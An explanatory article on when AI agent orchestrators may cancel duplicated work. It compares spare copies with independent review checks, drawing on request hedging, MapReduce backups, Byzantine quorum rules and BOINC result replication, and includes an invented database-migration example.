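# Cancelling redundant work in AI agent pipelines: when a saving removes a safety check

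## What does it mean to cancel work in an agent pipeline?

In computing, redundant work is work that a system deliberately does more than once, usually because one attempt may be slow or fail. If one server is slow to reply, a web service can send a second copy of the request, called a hedged request, to another server, use whichever reply comes first and cancel the other request. Cancelling loses almost nothing, since both servers were going to return the same thing. Software that uses several AI models on one task now duplicates and cancels work in much the same way, but the cancelled work may be another model's attempt to find out whether the first answer is wrong.

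### Agents, orchestrators and pipelines

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, says there is no consensus on the definition, but that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The ability to act matters most here because an agent can update a customer database or make a payment, so its mistakes can have side effects, which are lasting changes outside the agent, such as a deleted row or a sent email.

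*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that runs the model in a loop, connects it to its tools and limits what it may do. The loop also contains the stop conditions, so whether an agent gets to finish depends partly on ordinary program code written in advance.

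An orchestrator is the program or agent that assigns work to other agents, collects their results and decides what happens next. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models do this job, one orchestrator plans the task, creates subagents while the work is under way, coordinates them and combines their results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can orchestrate in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the model can decide turn by turn what to start next, or it can write a script at the outset that coordinates the agents. A scripted run may involve dozens to hundreds of agents, up to a limit of 1,000. This difference matters for cancellation because a person can read a script's stopping rule before the run starts, while a model that decides turn by turn may have no fixed rule to read.

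Strictly, a pipeline is work done in ordered stages, where each stage uses the previous stage's output. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists it alongside supervision by a single agent, discussion among equals, and "map-reduce", which splits a job into parallel pieces and merges the results. Real systems mix these structures, so "pipeline" here means any arrangement in which agents' results feed a later step, including stages where several agents run in parallel.

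### Why several agents do overlapping work

Much parallel work does not overlap. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes "sectioning", which splits a task into independent parts, from "voting", which runs the same task several times. Cancelling a section leaves part of the job undone. When several attempts overlap, it is tempting to save work by cancelling one, because the pipeline still has an answer from the others.

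One reason to run overlapping work is speed. Agents take unpredictable amounts of time, and a single straggler, a worker much slower than others doing comparable work, can hold up everything that depends on it. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), a manager draws up several plans for one task and gives each plan to its own team of agents, so that a slow team doesn't have to delay the answer. Because each team follows a different plan, though, the teams aren't duplicates and can reach different answers.

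Developers also duplicate work to compare alternatives. According to a reply in the user forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?*, the code editor Cursor can send one prompt to several models, each working in an isolated copy of the project, and the user keeps the result they like best. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes an automated version, a "tournament", in which agents attempt the same task by different approaches and a judging agent compares the results in pairs. Stopping early defeats the purpose here, because unfinished attempts can't be compared.

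Voting means asking several agents the same question and taking the most common answer. It helps to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that workers often inherit the same search result or premise, so they may all repeat any error in it. A large margin can then come from a single mistake, and adding a few more agents that rely on the same evidence would only widen the margin.

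The remaining kind of work is the independent check, in which a worker that could reach a different conclusion tries to find out whether another result is wrong. Developers use such checks on a large scale. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the programmer Jarred Sumner moved the software project Bun from one programming language to another, producing roughly 750,000 lines of new code. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file. Anthropic also sells checking as a service. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes teams of agents that inspect each proposed code change, taking about 20 minutes and costing 15 to 25 dollars per review on average. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login checks of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not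 have caught the problem themselves. Anthropic chose this example to describe its own product, and it doesn't show how often reviews catch such faults, but it does illustrate that the purpose of a slow check is to find faults that a quick look misses.

An independent check differs from an interchangeable copy, which is redundant work whose result should match the one the pipeline already has. Cancelling a copy loses only a duplicate, but cancelling a check may lose dissent, meaning a result or message that disagrees with the answer the pipeline is about to accept. The two can look identical to the orchestrator, since each is an agent that is still running and has not returned anything.

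### Waiting for all the branches, or for one

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, names two ways of running branches in parallel. In constructive parallelism every branch must finish, while in competitive parallelism one branch is enough and the system can cancel the rest. In Wei's example of a bug fix, two agents first read different files, and the analysis needs both files, so it has to wait for both agents. Later, two agents try alternative repairs, and testing can begin as soon as either repair succeeds.

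Someone has to label each set of branches to show whether all of them must finish or only one, and the label can be wrong. Wei considers a planner that requires two repairs to succeed when only one of them can work. The system retries the failing repair, tries to patch it and finally asks for a new plan, so the error wastes a lot of work but is easy to notice. If the planner instead requires only one branch when all of them needed to finish, the run ends early and under budget and looks successful, so nothing reveals the error.

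Reviewers are easy to mislabel in this way because each returns an approval or a rejection, so they look like rival attempts at one job. A quorum is the number of results a system waits for before it acts, and it can describe both of Wei's cases as well as those in between. With three branches, a quorum of three is constructive, a quorum of one is competitive, and "two approvals out of three" falls between them. But a quorum specifies only how many results are needed, not what each reviewer examined.

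### What sets off a cancellation

The simplest trigger for cancelling work is a first success. In the early-stop mode described in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, the first answer from any team becomes the final answer, and the manager immediately shuts down the whole system.

Another common trigger is a majority of matching answers, or something close to one. *Intra-request branch orchestration for efficient LLM reasoning* (2025) presents a system that runs up to *c* lines of reasoning, or branches, on one question. It ends the request when at least α·*c* branches have given the same answer or at least β·*c* branches have given any answer, where 0 < α < β < 1. Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 10, α is 0.4 and β is 0.7. The request then ends after four matching answers or seven answers of any kind. The formula therefore permits stopping without a majority,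 even though the other six branches might have agreed on a different answer.

A pipeline can also cancel work when a step fails. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant that runs on the user's own computer, breaks a spoken command into steps and, if an essential step fails, skips the steps after it. This makes sense when the later steps depend on the failed one. If the same rule were applied to reviewers, one rejection would cancel the remaining reviews. The faulty change would still be blocked, but its author wouldn't learn about any other defects those reviews might have found.

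Timeouts stop work because it is slow. In *AnovaX*, a background process checks the running agents every half second and kills any that has exceeded its time limit, which is at most one minute. Anthropic's Claude Code instead restarts an agent that has produced no output for too long, not counting the time it spends waiting for its own tools. A reviewer running a long test would therefore be left alone, even though it would exceed a simple limit on total running time.

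A budget works like a timeout, but it limits money, tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) or rounds of work instead of time. The sample program in Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) limits a manager agent to ten rounds, three stalls and two fresh starts. A budget can also stop a check before it begins. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Code Review*, once the customer reaches the monthly spending cap, the review service skips the review and leaves a comment to that effect.

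Finally, a person can cancel work. A Claude Code user can select one agent or a whole run and press a key to stop it. Only this trigger gives someone a chance to ask what the agent was doing. The automatic rules above stop agents based on results, elapsed time and metered usage, regardless of whether an agent was a spare copy or a check.

### Efficiency cancellation and safety stop

An efficiency cancellation stops work to save time or money, while a safety stop halts work because it is or may be doing harm, as when an agent has begun deleting the wrong files. IMDA describes working arrangements in which a person can pause an agent at any time, and most people would want that to stay quick and easy. The two kinds of stop may use the same key or the same line of code, but it would be a bad idea to guard both with one rule. Halting a harmless agent wastes a few minutes of work, but failing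 to halt a harmful one may do damage that nobody can undo, so doubt is a reason to stop. When an efficiency cancellation is aimed at a check, doubt is a reason to wait, because cutting the check off just before it finds something is worse than letting it run on for no benefit. Requiring written reasons or a second signature might be sensible before a pipeline drops a reviewer, but dangerous before an operator halts an agent that is wrecking a server.

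Some cancellations both save money and prevent harm. Anthropic says it limits each run to 1,000 agents to prevent runaway loops, which are expensive and hazardous. A checker can also cause harm, for instance by mistakenly running a destructive test on the live system, and somebody should then stop it at once. That leaves the check unfinished, so the pipeline should not continue as though it had passed.

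### An example: the database migration

In an invented example, an online shop wants each email address to appear only once in its customer records, so an agent writes a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a live database and converts its data. The orchestrator starts three reviewing agents at the same time, with the rule that two approvals are enough.

| Reviewer | What it does | Time needed | Outcome |
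|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the script | 2 minutes | Approves |
| B | Reads the script and runs the unit tests (small automatic tests of separate pieces of code) | 5 minutes | Approves |
| C | Replays the migration on a copy of the live data | 14 minutes | Cancelled at minute 5 |

At minute 5 the orchestrator has its two approvals. It cancels C, saves nine minutes and runs the migration, which deletes customer rows. The script removes "duplicates" before imposing the new rule, but some separate customers in the live data share an address, such as a married couple or the staff of a small firm. A took the deletion for cleanup. B's tests use a few made-up customers, each with a different address. Only C was working with data that included shared addresses, and it would have found the problem.

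No component malfunctioned. The record shows two approvals and no objections, which is accurate but misleading. It could easily omit C entirely. In Claude Code, a stopped agent returns an empty value, and Anthropic's sample script filters out empty values before returning the results.

Counting votes would not have helped either. If C had finished and rejected the change, the vote would have been two to one, and the rule would still have let the migration through. C could have provided a list of missing customers, which anyone could have confirmed by looking. Waiting nine minutes for C is only worthwhile if such a finding can override two approvals.

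At minute 5, the orchestrator could instead have held the migration until C finished, or run the migration and let C continue, so that a warning would arrive nine minutes late but while a fresh backup was still at hand. Cancelling C used the fewest resources, and it would have been the right choice if C had been a second copy of B. The design question is what information an orchestrator needs about unfinished work before it may cancel it, and whether the action that the work was checking should go ahead in the meantime.

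## How do large computer systems hedge requests and cancel the spare copies?

Engineers of large web services worked out rules for cancelling duplicated work long before AI agents existed. *The Tail at Scale* (2013), by Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso of Google, described the main techniques, and current software still follows them closely. The "tail" is the small share of replies that take far longer than the rest.

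### How rare delays become common

A single web search may need answers from hundreds or thousands of servers, because no one machine holds all the data. Engineers call this fan-out, and the user has to wait for the slowest server. Dean and Barroso imagine a server that usually replies in 10 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) but takes more than a second once in every 100 requests. If a request needs 100 such servers, the chance that all of them are quick is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The share of requests that take more than a second is therefore

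1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Making each server more reliable has a limited effect. If a request must wait for responses from 2,000 servers, and each server is slow only once in 10,000 requests, nearly one request in five is still slow.

Dean and Barroso also report measurements from a real Google service. The 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, was 10 ms for one randomly chosen server but 140 ms for all the servers that a request needed. When the service waited for only 95% of the servers, this latency fell to 70 ms, so the slowest 5% accounted for half the delay.

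Servers slow down for many reasons. Programs on the same machine compete for its processor and disk, solid-state drives pause to reclaim space, processors slow down to avoid overheating, and requests queue behind other requests. Dean and Barroso thought it impractical to remove every cause. But most of these causes have nothing to do with the particular request, so another server can probably answer it promptly.

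### Hedged requests

The extra load from hedging depends on how long the client, the program making the request, waits before sending the second copy. Dean and Barroso suggest waiting until the 95th percentile of the usual response time. By then 95% of requests have finished, so the client sends a second copy of only the remaining 5%, which raises the load on the servers by about 5%.

A few extra requests can greatly reduce delays. Suppose again that each server is slow once in 100 requests, independently of the others. Two copies of a request sent to different servers are then both slow only once in 10,000 times, and the share of slow requests among those that need 100 servers falls from 63% to about 1%. In a Google test, a client read 1,000 values from BigTable, a database spread over 100 servers, and sent a second copy of any request still unanswered after 10 ms. The 99.9th-percentile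 time to retrieve all the values fell from 1,800 ms to 74 ms, and the client sent only 2% more requests.

Companies still use hedging. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests it in guidance for customers of its DynamoDB database who need very low 99th percentile latency. *How Global Payments Inc. improved their tail latency using request hedging*, a post by Sarvepalli on Amazon's own blog, describes one such customer, a payments company.

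More elaborate methods don't necessarily do better than hedging on the slowest requests. Bogdan (2026), in *Predicting, Fast and Slow*, examined Heimdall, a small neural network that predicts whether a solid-state drive will be slow to answer a read and, if so, sends the read to a second drive with the same data. In the logs published with Heimdall, Heimdall had the lower average latency on all six pairs of workloads, but plain hedging had the lower 99.9th-percentile latency on all six, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9. This is probably because a correct prediction avoids the wait before hedging, which lowers the average, while hedging also sends a second copy of slow reads that the network wrongly expected to be fast. In Bogdan's tests, Heimdall's predictions were often wrong, and on the median workload it labelled 52% of reads as slow when only 30% were.

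### Tied requests

A client that waits until the 95th-percentile latency before sending a second copy helps only the slowest few percent of requests. Sending both copies at once would help more requests, but two servers might each do the whole job. Dean and Barroso solve this with tied requests, where the client queues a copy at each of two servers and tells each server about the other. When one server starts on the request, it sends a cancellation message, and the other server drops its copy or moves it far down the queue. This works well when most of the delay comes from queueing, because in many services a request takes a fairly predictable time once a server has started on it.

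Cancellation messages take a short time to arrive, so if both queues are empty, both servers may start the request before either message gets through. The client can reduce this risk by waiting twice the average network delay (1 ms or less in a modern data centre) before it sends the second copy.

Google tested tied requests on small disk reads, first on a mostly idle cluster (a group of servers that work together) and then while a large sorting job was also using the same disks. Each cell shows the time within which the given share of reads finished.

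| Share of reads | Idle cluster, one copy | Idle cluster, tied | Busy cluster, one copy | Busy cluster, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 ms | 16 ms | 24 ms | 19 ms |
| 90% | 38 ms | 29 ms | 56 ms | 38 ms |
| 99% | 67 ms | 42 ms | 108 ms | 67 ms |
| 99.9% | 98 ms | 61 ms | 159 ms | 108 ms |

With tied requests, the busy cluster was almost as fast as the idle cluster had been without them, so Google could run both jobs on the same machines. The duplicates added less than 1% to disk use, which means nearly all the cancellations arrived in time.

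The client could instead check each server's queue length and send one copy to the server with the shortest queue. Dean and Barroso found this less effective because queues can change before the request arrives, servers can't easily estimate how long their waiting work will take, and many clients may pick the same lightly loaded server at once.

### Cancelling at the start or at the finish

With a tied request, the system cancels the spare copy when one server starts work, while with a hedged request it waits until one server finishes. Which is better depends on how busy the servers are and how much their working times vary. In *Efficient Redundancy Techniques for Latency Reduction in Cloud Systems*, Joshi, Soljanin and Wornell (2015) compared the two for a job copied to *n* identical servers. Let *X* be the time a server needs for one copy, and E[*X*] its average. If the system cancels at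 the start, only one copy runs, so the job uses E[*X*] of server time. If it cancels at the finish, all *n* servers work until the fastest is done, so the job uses *n* times the average of the shortest of *n* such times.

One of their examples has four servers, and each copy of a request takes a fixed 2 seconds plus a random, exponentially distributed time that averages 2 seconds.

- If the system cancels at the start, a job takes 4 seconds on average and uses 4 seconds of server time.
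- If it cancels at the finish, the random part shrinks to the fastest of four, which averages half a second. A job takes only 2.5 seconds, but four servers spend that long on it, so it uses 10 seconds of server time.

When the servers are mostly idle, it is better to let every copy run and cancel the rest once one finishes. But four servers can do only four seconds of work per second, so they can handle at most one job per second if they cancel the spare copies when the first one starts, and 0.4 if they wait until the first one finishes. As traffic grows, queues build up much sooner in the system that lets every copy run.

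The result reverses when servers are usually fast but occasionally very slow. Suppose a copy takes 1 second on average nine times out of ten and 20 seconds on average the tenth time. A single copy then uses 2.9 seconds of server time on average. If the system runs two copies and cancels the slower one when the faster one finishes, they use only about 1.35 seconds in total. The duplicate saves both time and money in this case because the system usually cancels a very slow copy early.

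Joshi and colleagues state the general condition in terms of the probability that a copy takes longer than *x*. If the logarithm of that probability is a concave function of *x*, as in the four-server example, a copy that has run for a while is likely to need less additional time, and cancelling at the start always uses less server time. If the logarithm is convex, a copy that has run for a long time probably still has a lot of time left, and racing to the finish is better at any load. *On the stability of redundancy models* (2019) adds that most of the recent theory concerns cancelling at the finish, because in practice redundancy is meant to exploit differences in servers' speed.

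These results assume that a cancelled copy stops immediately and that nobody needs its answer. The theory models how long each copy runs, but not what it outputs.

### When hedging makes things slower

Extra copies take up capacity, and if they take up too much, everybody waits longer. Vulimiri, Godfrey and colleagues (2013), in *Low Latency via Redundancy*, calculated the limit for a system that sends every request to two servers and lets both copies run to the end. Let ρ be the share of time for which the servers would be busy without duplicates, and let a request take 1 second of work on average, with exponentially distributed times. Without duplicates, the average response time is 1/(1 − ρ). Duplication doubles the load, so each copy takes 1/(1 − 2ρ) on average, but the client waits for only the faster copy, which takes half as long:

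1 / (2(1 − 2ρ)).

This is smaller than 1/(1 − ρ) only when ρ is below one third. The limit differs for other patterns of working time, but it can't exceed 50%, because doubling a greater load would need more capacity than exists. In simulations, the limit was about 26% when every request took the same time, and Vulimiri and colleagues conjecture that it is never lower.

In the same case, if the losing copy stops as soon as the other finishes, the formula of Joshi and colleagues shows that the two servers work for half a second each on average. That total of 1 second is no more than a single copy would have used, whereas letting both copies finish would double the work.

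Delaying the second copy keeps the extra load to 5% only while response times stay as they were when engineers chose the delay. If traffic grows and replies slow down, more requests outlast the delay, so the client sends more copies, which slow replies further. *Reducing Tail Latency via Safe and Simple Duplication* (Bashir, Faisal and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect on a test cluster of ten storage servers, where a client sent a second copy after 480 ms. When the original requests used 10 to 20% of the disks' capacity, hedging and the other duplication schemes all lowered the 99th-percentile response time. At 40 to 50% and above, hedging overloaded the cluster and the queues kept growing.

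Bashir and colleagues avoided the problem by giving duplicates a lower priority, so that a server works on one only when no original request is waiting. Their system also removes a duplicate as soon as the other copy finishes, since even a waiting duplicate takes up memory and connections. The system remained stable at high load. On a larger cluster in a public cloud, at medium load, 99th-percentile latency was 4.6 times lower than without duplication. However, every part of the system that might become congested must recognise duplicates and treat them differently.

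Good load balancing, which means sending each request to the right server, can make hedging unnecessary. Primorac, Argyraki and Bugnion (2021), in *When to Hedge in Interactive Services*, found many realistic situations in which no form of hedging was faster than the best possible load balancing without it. However, their system, LÆDGE, combines such load balancing with hedging that avoids unnecessary congestion, and improved 99th-percentile latency by up to 49% on servers that were 60% busy. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of 26 studies of how services recover from faults, found that hedging cuts 99th-percentile latency by up to 40% but reduces the number of requests a system can handle when capacity is tight.

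Hedging also fails if whatever slows one copy slows the other too, a limit that Dean and Barroso acknowledge but expected to be uncommon. However, in *PonyTail*, Wodislawski and Morrison (2026) traced slow requests in five services and found that the cause was sometimes the request itself. A search engine and a speech recogniser repeated certain steps more often for some inputs than for others. A second server would have to repeat the same steps, so hedging such a request would probably double the work and save no time. Better code shortened the search engine's working times by 46%. An unusually hard task might slow two AI agents in the same way.

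### Which replies cancel the rest

So far the winning reply has been a successful one, but servers also return errors, and a client needs a rule for those. gRPC, a framework through which programs call functions on other machines, has an explicit one. According to gRPC's *Request Hedging*, the client sends the original request, then another copy each time a set delay passes without success, up to a maximum that can't exceed five. If the developer sets no delay, all the copies go out at once. What happens next depends on the reply:

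- A success cancels all the other copies, and the client passes the reply to the application.
- An error that the developer has listed as "non-fatal" leaves the other copies running, and the client sends the next copy immediately.
- Any other error cancels all the other copies, and the application receives the error.

Cancelling the other copies after an error makes sense if the request itself is faulty, because every server would reject it, but it makes less sense if only one server has a problem. The developer has to list in advance the errors that should not trigger cancellation. If the list omits one, a single server's failure can cancel a copy that was about to succeed. The rule depends only on status codes, so a wrong answer with a success code also cancels the other copies.

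MongoDB, a widely used database, had the same difficulty with hedged reads, which could send a read to two servers and use the first response. In *Clarify policy for when responses to hedged requests should cancel outstanding requests*, an entry in its public issue tracker, Wangensteen pointed out that an error from one server, unless it was one of two exempt types, usually cancelled the read on the other. The cancelled read might have succeeded, and the client then had to start again, which defeated the purpose of hedging. The rule was also fixed in the networking code, where the developers who relied on it could not change it. Wangensteen proposed a clear policy, perhaps with a setting for each request, but MongoDB closed the entry as "Won't Fix". According to MongoDB's *Hedged Read Option*, the company deprecated hedged reads in version 8.0 and removed them in version 8.1, which ignores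 the option and logs a warning.

gRPC also has a safeguard against overload. The client keeps a count for each server name, which starts at 10 in the sample settings. A failure lowers the count by 1 and a success raises it by 0.1, and the client sends extra copies only while the count is above 5. Five failures in a row therefore stop the hedging, and it takes ten successes to make up for one failure. A server can also tell the client directly to send no more copies. Support is uneven, though: gRPC provides an example in Java but lists hedging as not yet available for C++ and not yet supported for Go.

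### Copies that change something

Hedging can run the same request twice, which is harmless when reading a value but not when charging a card. Dean and Barroso say their techniques are best suited to operations that make no critical changes to a system's data. They saw less need to hedge changes because a service can often save a change after replying to the user. When the stored copies of the data must agree exactly, systems commonly use quorum methods, which involve only three to five servers and already tolerate a slow one. In Microsoft's developer guide *Transient fault handling with gRPC retries*, Newton-King advises enabling hedging only for functions that a server can safely run several times.

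Cancellation doesn't remove the danger, because the cancelled copy may already have run or may still be on its way. Suppose a customer changes a delivery address to Oak Street and the request gets stuck in the network. The client sends a second copy, which succeeds. The customer then changes the address to Elm Street, but the stuck request arrives and changes it back to Oak Street. AWS's *Timestamp writes for write hedging in Amazon DynamoDB* describes a way to prevent this. Each change carries a timestamp, and an older change can't overwrite a newer one. Both copies of a hedged change carry the time of the first attempt, so the late copy has no effect.

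Google's MapReduce, a system for processing large data sets on many machines, runs backup copies of unfinished tasks and keeps each copy's work private. Dean and Ghemawat (2004) explain in *MapReduce* that the system splits a job into many tasks, and that a few slow machines often delay the end of the job. A faulty disk may read at 1 megabyte per second instead of 30, and one bug turned off the processors' fast memory, which made the affected machines more than a hundred times slower. When a job is nearly complete, the coordinating program starts a backup of every task still running and counts a task as done when either copy finishes. The backups typically increase the computing resources used by no more than a few percent, and a large sorting job took 44% longer without them.

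Each copy of a task writes its results to its own temporary files. When a first-stage copy finishes, it sends the names of its files to the coordinating program, which ignores them if another copy has already completed the task. When a final-stage copy finishes, it renames its file to the official output name in a single step that can't be left half done. The job therefore keeps exactly one copy's output for each task, even if the other copy never received a cancellation and ran to the end.

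This makes the duplicates safe, but they are interchangeable only if the task is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. Dean and Ghemawat say that the vast majority of their tasks were deterministic, and that the system guarantees less for the others. When a task isn't deterministic, two later tasks may read the output of different runs of it, and the final results may not match any single run of the whole program. AI agents generally aren't deterministic, so a developer who copies this design for them gets the orderly saving of results without the assurance that the discarded result was the same as the saved one.

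### Answering without every server

In some systems, the client goes ahead without the full answer. Google's search systems occasionally return a "good enough" reply once enough servers have responded, and they leave out the rest. This loses information because each server holds different data. Dean and Barroso justify it by estimating that a particular server has the best result for less than one in 1,000 queries. Keeping copies of the most important documents on several servers further reduces the risk of losing the best result. Google also tunes its systems to keep such replies rare. In the migration example, the cancelled reviewer had the only evidence of the fault, so no estimate of this kind could have justified going ahead.

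Google's systems can also skip nonessential subsystems. If the advertisements or the spelling correction don't arrive in time, the user gets the search results without them. Someone had to decide beforehand that the page is still useful without those parts.

A request that triggers an unknown bug could crash thousands of servers at once. To guard against this, a system can first send a request to one or two servers, as a canary request, and wait for a reply. If they answer properly within a reasonable time, the system sends the request to the rest. If they crash or hang, it marks the request as dangerous and stops sending it, instead of trying another server as it would when hedging. The wait is short, because one server usually answers much sooner than the slowest of thousands. Google's large search systems use canaries for nearly every request.

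Finally, a system can put a slow server on probation and stop sending it users' requests. The system still sends it shadow requests, only to measure how fast it replies, and brings it back once the replies are quick again. If the system cancelled the shadow requests to save work, it wouldn't detect that the server had recovered.

### The techniques compared

| Technique | What triggers the cancellation | What it saves | What it assumes |
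|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged request | One copy returns a success, or in gRPC an error not listed as non-fatal | The wait for the slowest few percent of replies | The server causes the delay, not the request; both replies would be the same; there is spare capacity |
| Tied request | One server starts on its copy | Queueing time, with almost no duplicate work | Queues cause most of the delay; cancellation messages arrive quickly |
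| Low-priority duplicate | Either copy finishes | The wait for stragglers, without delaying original requests | Every part that may become congested can recognise and remove duplicates |
| MapReduce backup task | Either copy finishes; the system ignores the other's result | The wait for stragglers at the end of a job | Tasks are deterministic; the system keeps only one copy's output |
| "Good enough" reply | Enough servers have answered | The wait for the slowest servers | A missing part rarely contains the best result |
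| Skipped subsystem | An optional part is late | The wait for that part | The reply is useful without it |
| Canary request | A test server crashes or hangs, so the other servers never receive the request | The servers that the request would have crashed | A request that is safe for one or two servers is safe for the rest |
| Probation | A server is much slower than others, so it gets only shadow requests | Delays to users' requests | The slowness is temporary and shadow requests show when it ends |

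## When can a second result be thrown away, and when is it evidence?

An orchestrator can only tell whether a second result is a spare copy or evidence if it knows how its workers can fail.

### When discarding a copy loses nothing

Suppose a system gives the same job to several workers, accepts the first reply and discards the rest. It loses nothing if:

- any correct reply will do;
- workers can be slow or crash, but never return a wrong answer; and
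- running a copy, even partly, has no side effects.

If workers never return wrong answers and any correct answer will do, later replies can't improve on the first. If the copies also have no side effects, it doesn't matter when the system stops the remaining ones.

Agents can break all of these conditions. A user may want the best of four designs rather than any one that works, and if two agents each email a customer, the customer gets two emails. For checks, the condition about wrong answers matters most, because a second reply that disagrees may be the only sign that the first is wrong.

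### How many matching replies are enough

Computer scientists distinguish crash faults, where a component stops, from Byzantine faults, where it may do anything, including return a plausible wrong value. The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in which generals must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

Suppose at most *f* workers can be faulty in this way. If *f* workers give the same answer, they could be exactly the faulty ones. If *f* + 1 workers give the same answer, at least one of them is sound, so the answer is correct. To be sure of getting *f* + 1 matching replies, the system needs that many sound workers, even if the faulty ones return wrong values or nothing at all. With *n* workers, this means

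*n* − *f* ≥ *f* + 1, so *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

For *f* = 1, the system therefore needs two matching replies and three workers. Suppose workers A, B and C each add up the same invoices.

| A | B | C | What the system can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | Still running | 120 is correct, and the system can cancel C |
| 120 | 150 | Still running | A or B is wrong, so the system must wait for C |
| 120 | 150 | 120 | 120 is correct |
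| 120 | No reply yet | Still running | B may only be slow and A may be wrong, so the system must wait |

Until two replies match, C's work is evidence, because with only two workers the system could detect a disagreement but not settle it. Once two replies match, C's work is an interchangeable copy again, and the system can drop it no matter how much of it is done.

Castro and Liskov (1999) use the same rule in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, where a client accepts a result after *f* + 1 matching replies. Their design needs 3*f* + 1 servers because the servers must also agree on the order of requests, and a faulty server can send different messages to different servers. When servers store data, the ones that answer a read may not be the ones that saved the latest change. In *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (1998), Malkhi and Reiter therefore make any two quorums share at least 2*f* + 1 servers,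 so that at least *f* + 1 of the shared servers are non-faulty. An orchestrator that only collects answers from separate workers needs just 2*f* + 1 workers.

These guarantees depend on choosing *f* correctly. If two of the three workers share a fault, they can outvote the sound one, and nobody can tell from the replies. The guarantees also require sound workers to give matching answers. Two good summaries of the same document will almost never match word for word, so somebody has to decide what counts as agreement.

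Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. Suppose two workers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. If the answer is a number and an error is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 wrong values, both workers return the same wrong number about once in 100,000 jobs. If the answer is "approve" or "reject", two wrong answers always match, so both workers return the same wrong answer about once in 100 jobs.

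Even ordinary processors can return wrong values. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few cores per several thousand machines that sometimes miscalculated without raising an error. Assuming that a server returns either a correct result or none is therefore an approximation, though it is good enough for most web requests.

### How BOINC checks volunteers' results

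BOINC, which scientists use to run calculations on computers lent by members of the public, can't rely on that approximation. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes a pool of about 700,000 devices with anonymous owners. Some devices have faulty hardware, and some owners fake results to earn credit, a public score for completed work.

BOINC handles crashes and wrong answers separately. If a copy of a job fails, BOINC automatically runs another, and BOINC's *Job processing (introduction)* warns developers not to confuse this with replication, which guards against copies that finish but return wrong results. Replication works as follows:

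1. The server creates several copies of a job. The minimum quorum is the number of copies that must finish successfully before BOINC compares them.
2. A program called the validator checks whether the results agree.
3. If a strict majority agree, the validator selects one as the canonical result, which BOINC treats as correct.
4. If not, the server sends out another copy. It continues until enough results agree or the job reaches a limit on the number of copies.

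A minimum quorum of two means that two results must agree. This is the *f* + 1 rule for *f* = 1, except that the server usually assigns a third worker only when the first two disagree or one fails to return a result.

A project can also create a spare copy at the start. BOINC's *JobReplication* gives examples with three initial copies and a quorum of two. In one, two results arrive by time 8 and agree, so BOINC accepts the answer without waiting for the third result, which adds nothing to it. In another, one computer never returns a result. The spare copy saves time here by completing the quorum at time 10, before BOINC stops waiting for the missing computer at time 13.

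Two correct results may not be identical, because different processors round numbers differently, so the validator has to allow small differences. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (Allen, Knispel and colleagues, 2013) describes how this works in Einstein@Home, a large project that looks for neutron stars in telescope data. Each result in this search lists the 100 most significant candidate signals. The validator first checks each file's format and whether its values are plausible, and slightly less than 1% of results fail. It then compares results from different volunteers, allowing differences of about one part in 100,000, and slightly less than 0.5% fail. The project had completed about 176 million results, so at that rate the comparison would have rejected several hundred thousand that had passed the first check.

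Einstein@Home used a quorum of three results in its first year and two after that. When it found its first new pulsar, the matching results came from a couple's home computer in Iowa and a mail server at a university in Mainz.

In some simulations, tiny rounding differences between computers grow until correct results no longer resemble each other. BOINC can then send every copy of a job to computers of the same type, which produce identical output. The results can then be compared, but the checks are presumably less independent, because a fault common to that type of computer would produce matching wrong results.

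Some jobs nearly always have the same answer, such as testing whether huge numbers are prime. A cheat could always return "no" and usually agree with the honest volunteers. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also return intermediate values from the calculation, which a cheat can't guess. Requiring reviewing agents to list the tests they ran and the outputs might help in a similar way, since such a list is much harder to match by accident than a bare approval.

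According to BOINC's *Job replication*, a project doesn't need to replicate jobs if it has another way to detect most wrong results, such as checking that a physical simulation conserves energy.

### Cancelling copies that are no longer needed

Anderson writes that once there is a canonical result, BOINC cancels any copies it hasn't yet sent out. In *Purge function*, forum user dcdc (2007) passed on an explanation of two commands for copies already on volunteers' computers. One stops a task immediately and is used when the project has withdrawn the job or the job has failed. The other is used when a canonical result exists, and stops a task only if the computer hasn't started it. The volunteer can still earn credit for a started task, and the server can't know whether it has seconds or hours left to run.

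Practice seems to vary. In *redundant result??* (sam, 2009), a volunteer for another project, GPUGRID, complained of losing hours of work to tasks marked as redundant, although the project's stated rule was never to cancel a running task. In Mr Anderson's forum thread *Abort job when not needed*, the Einstein@Home administrator Bernd Machenschalk said that BOINC could not stop a running task from the server, which conflicts with the explanation of the two commands.

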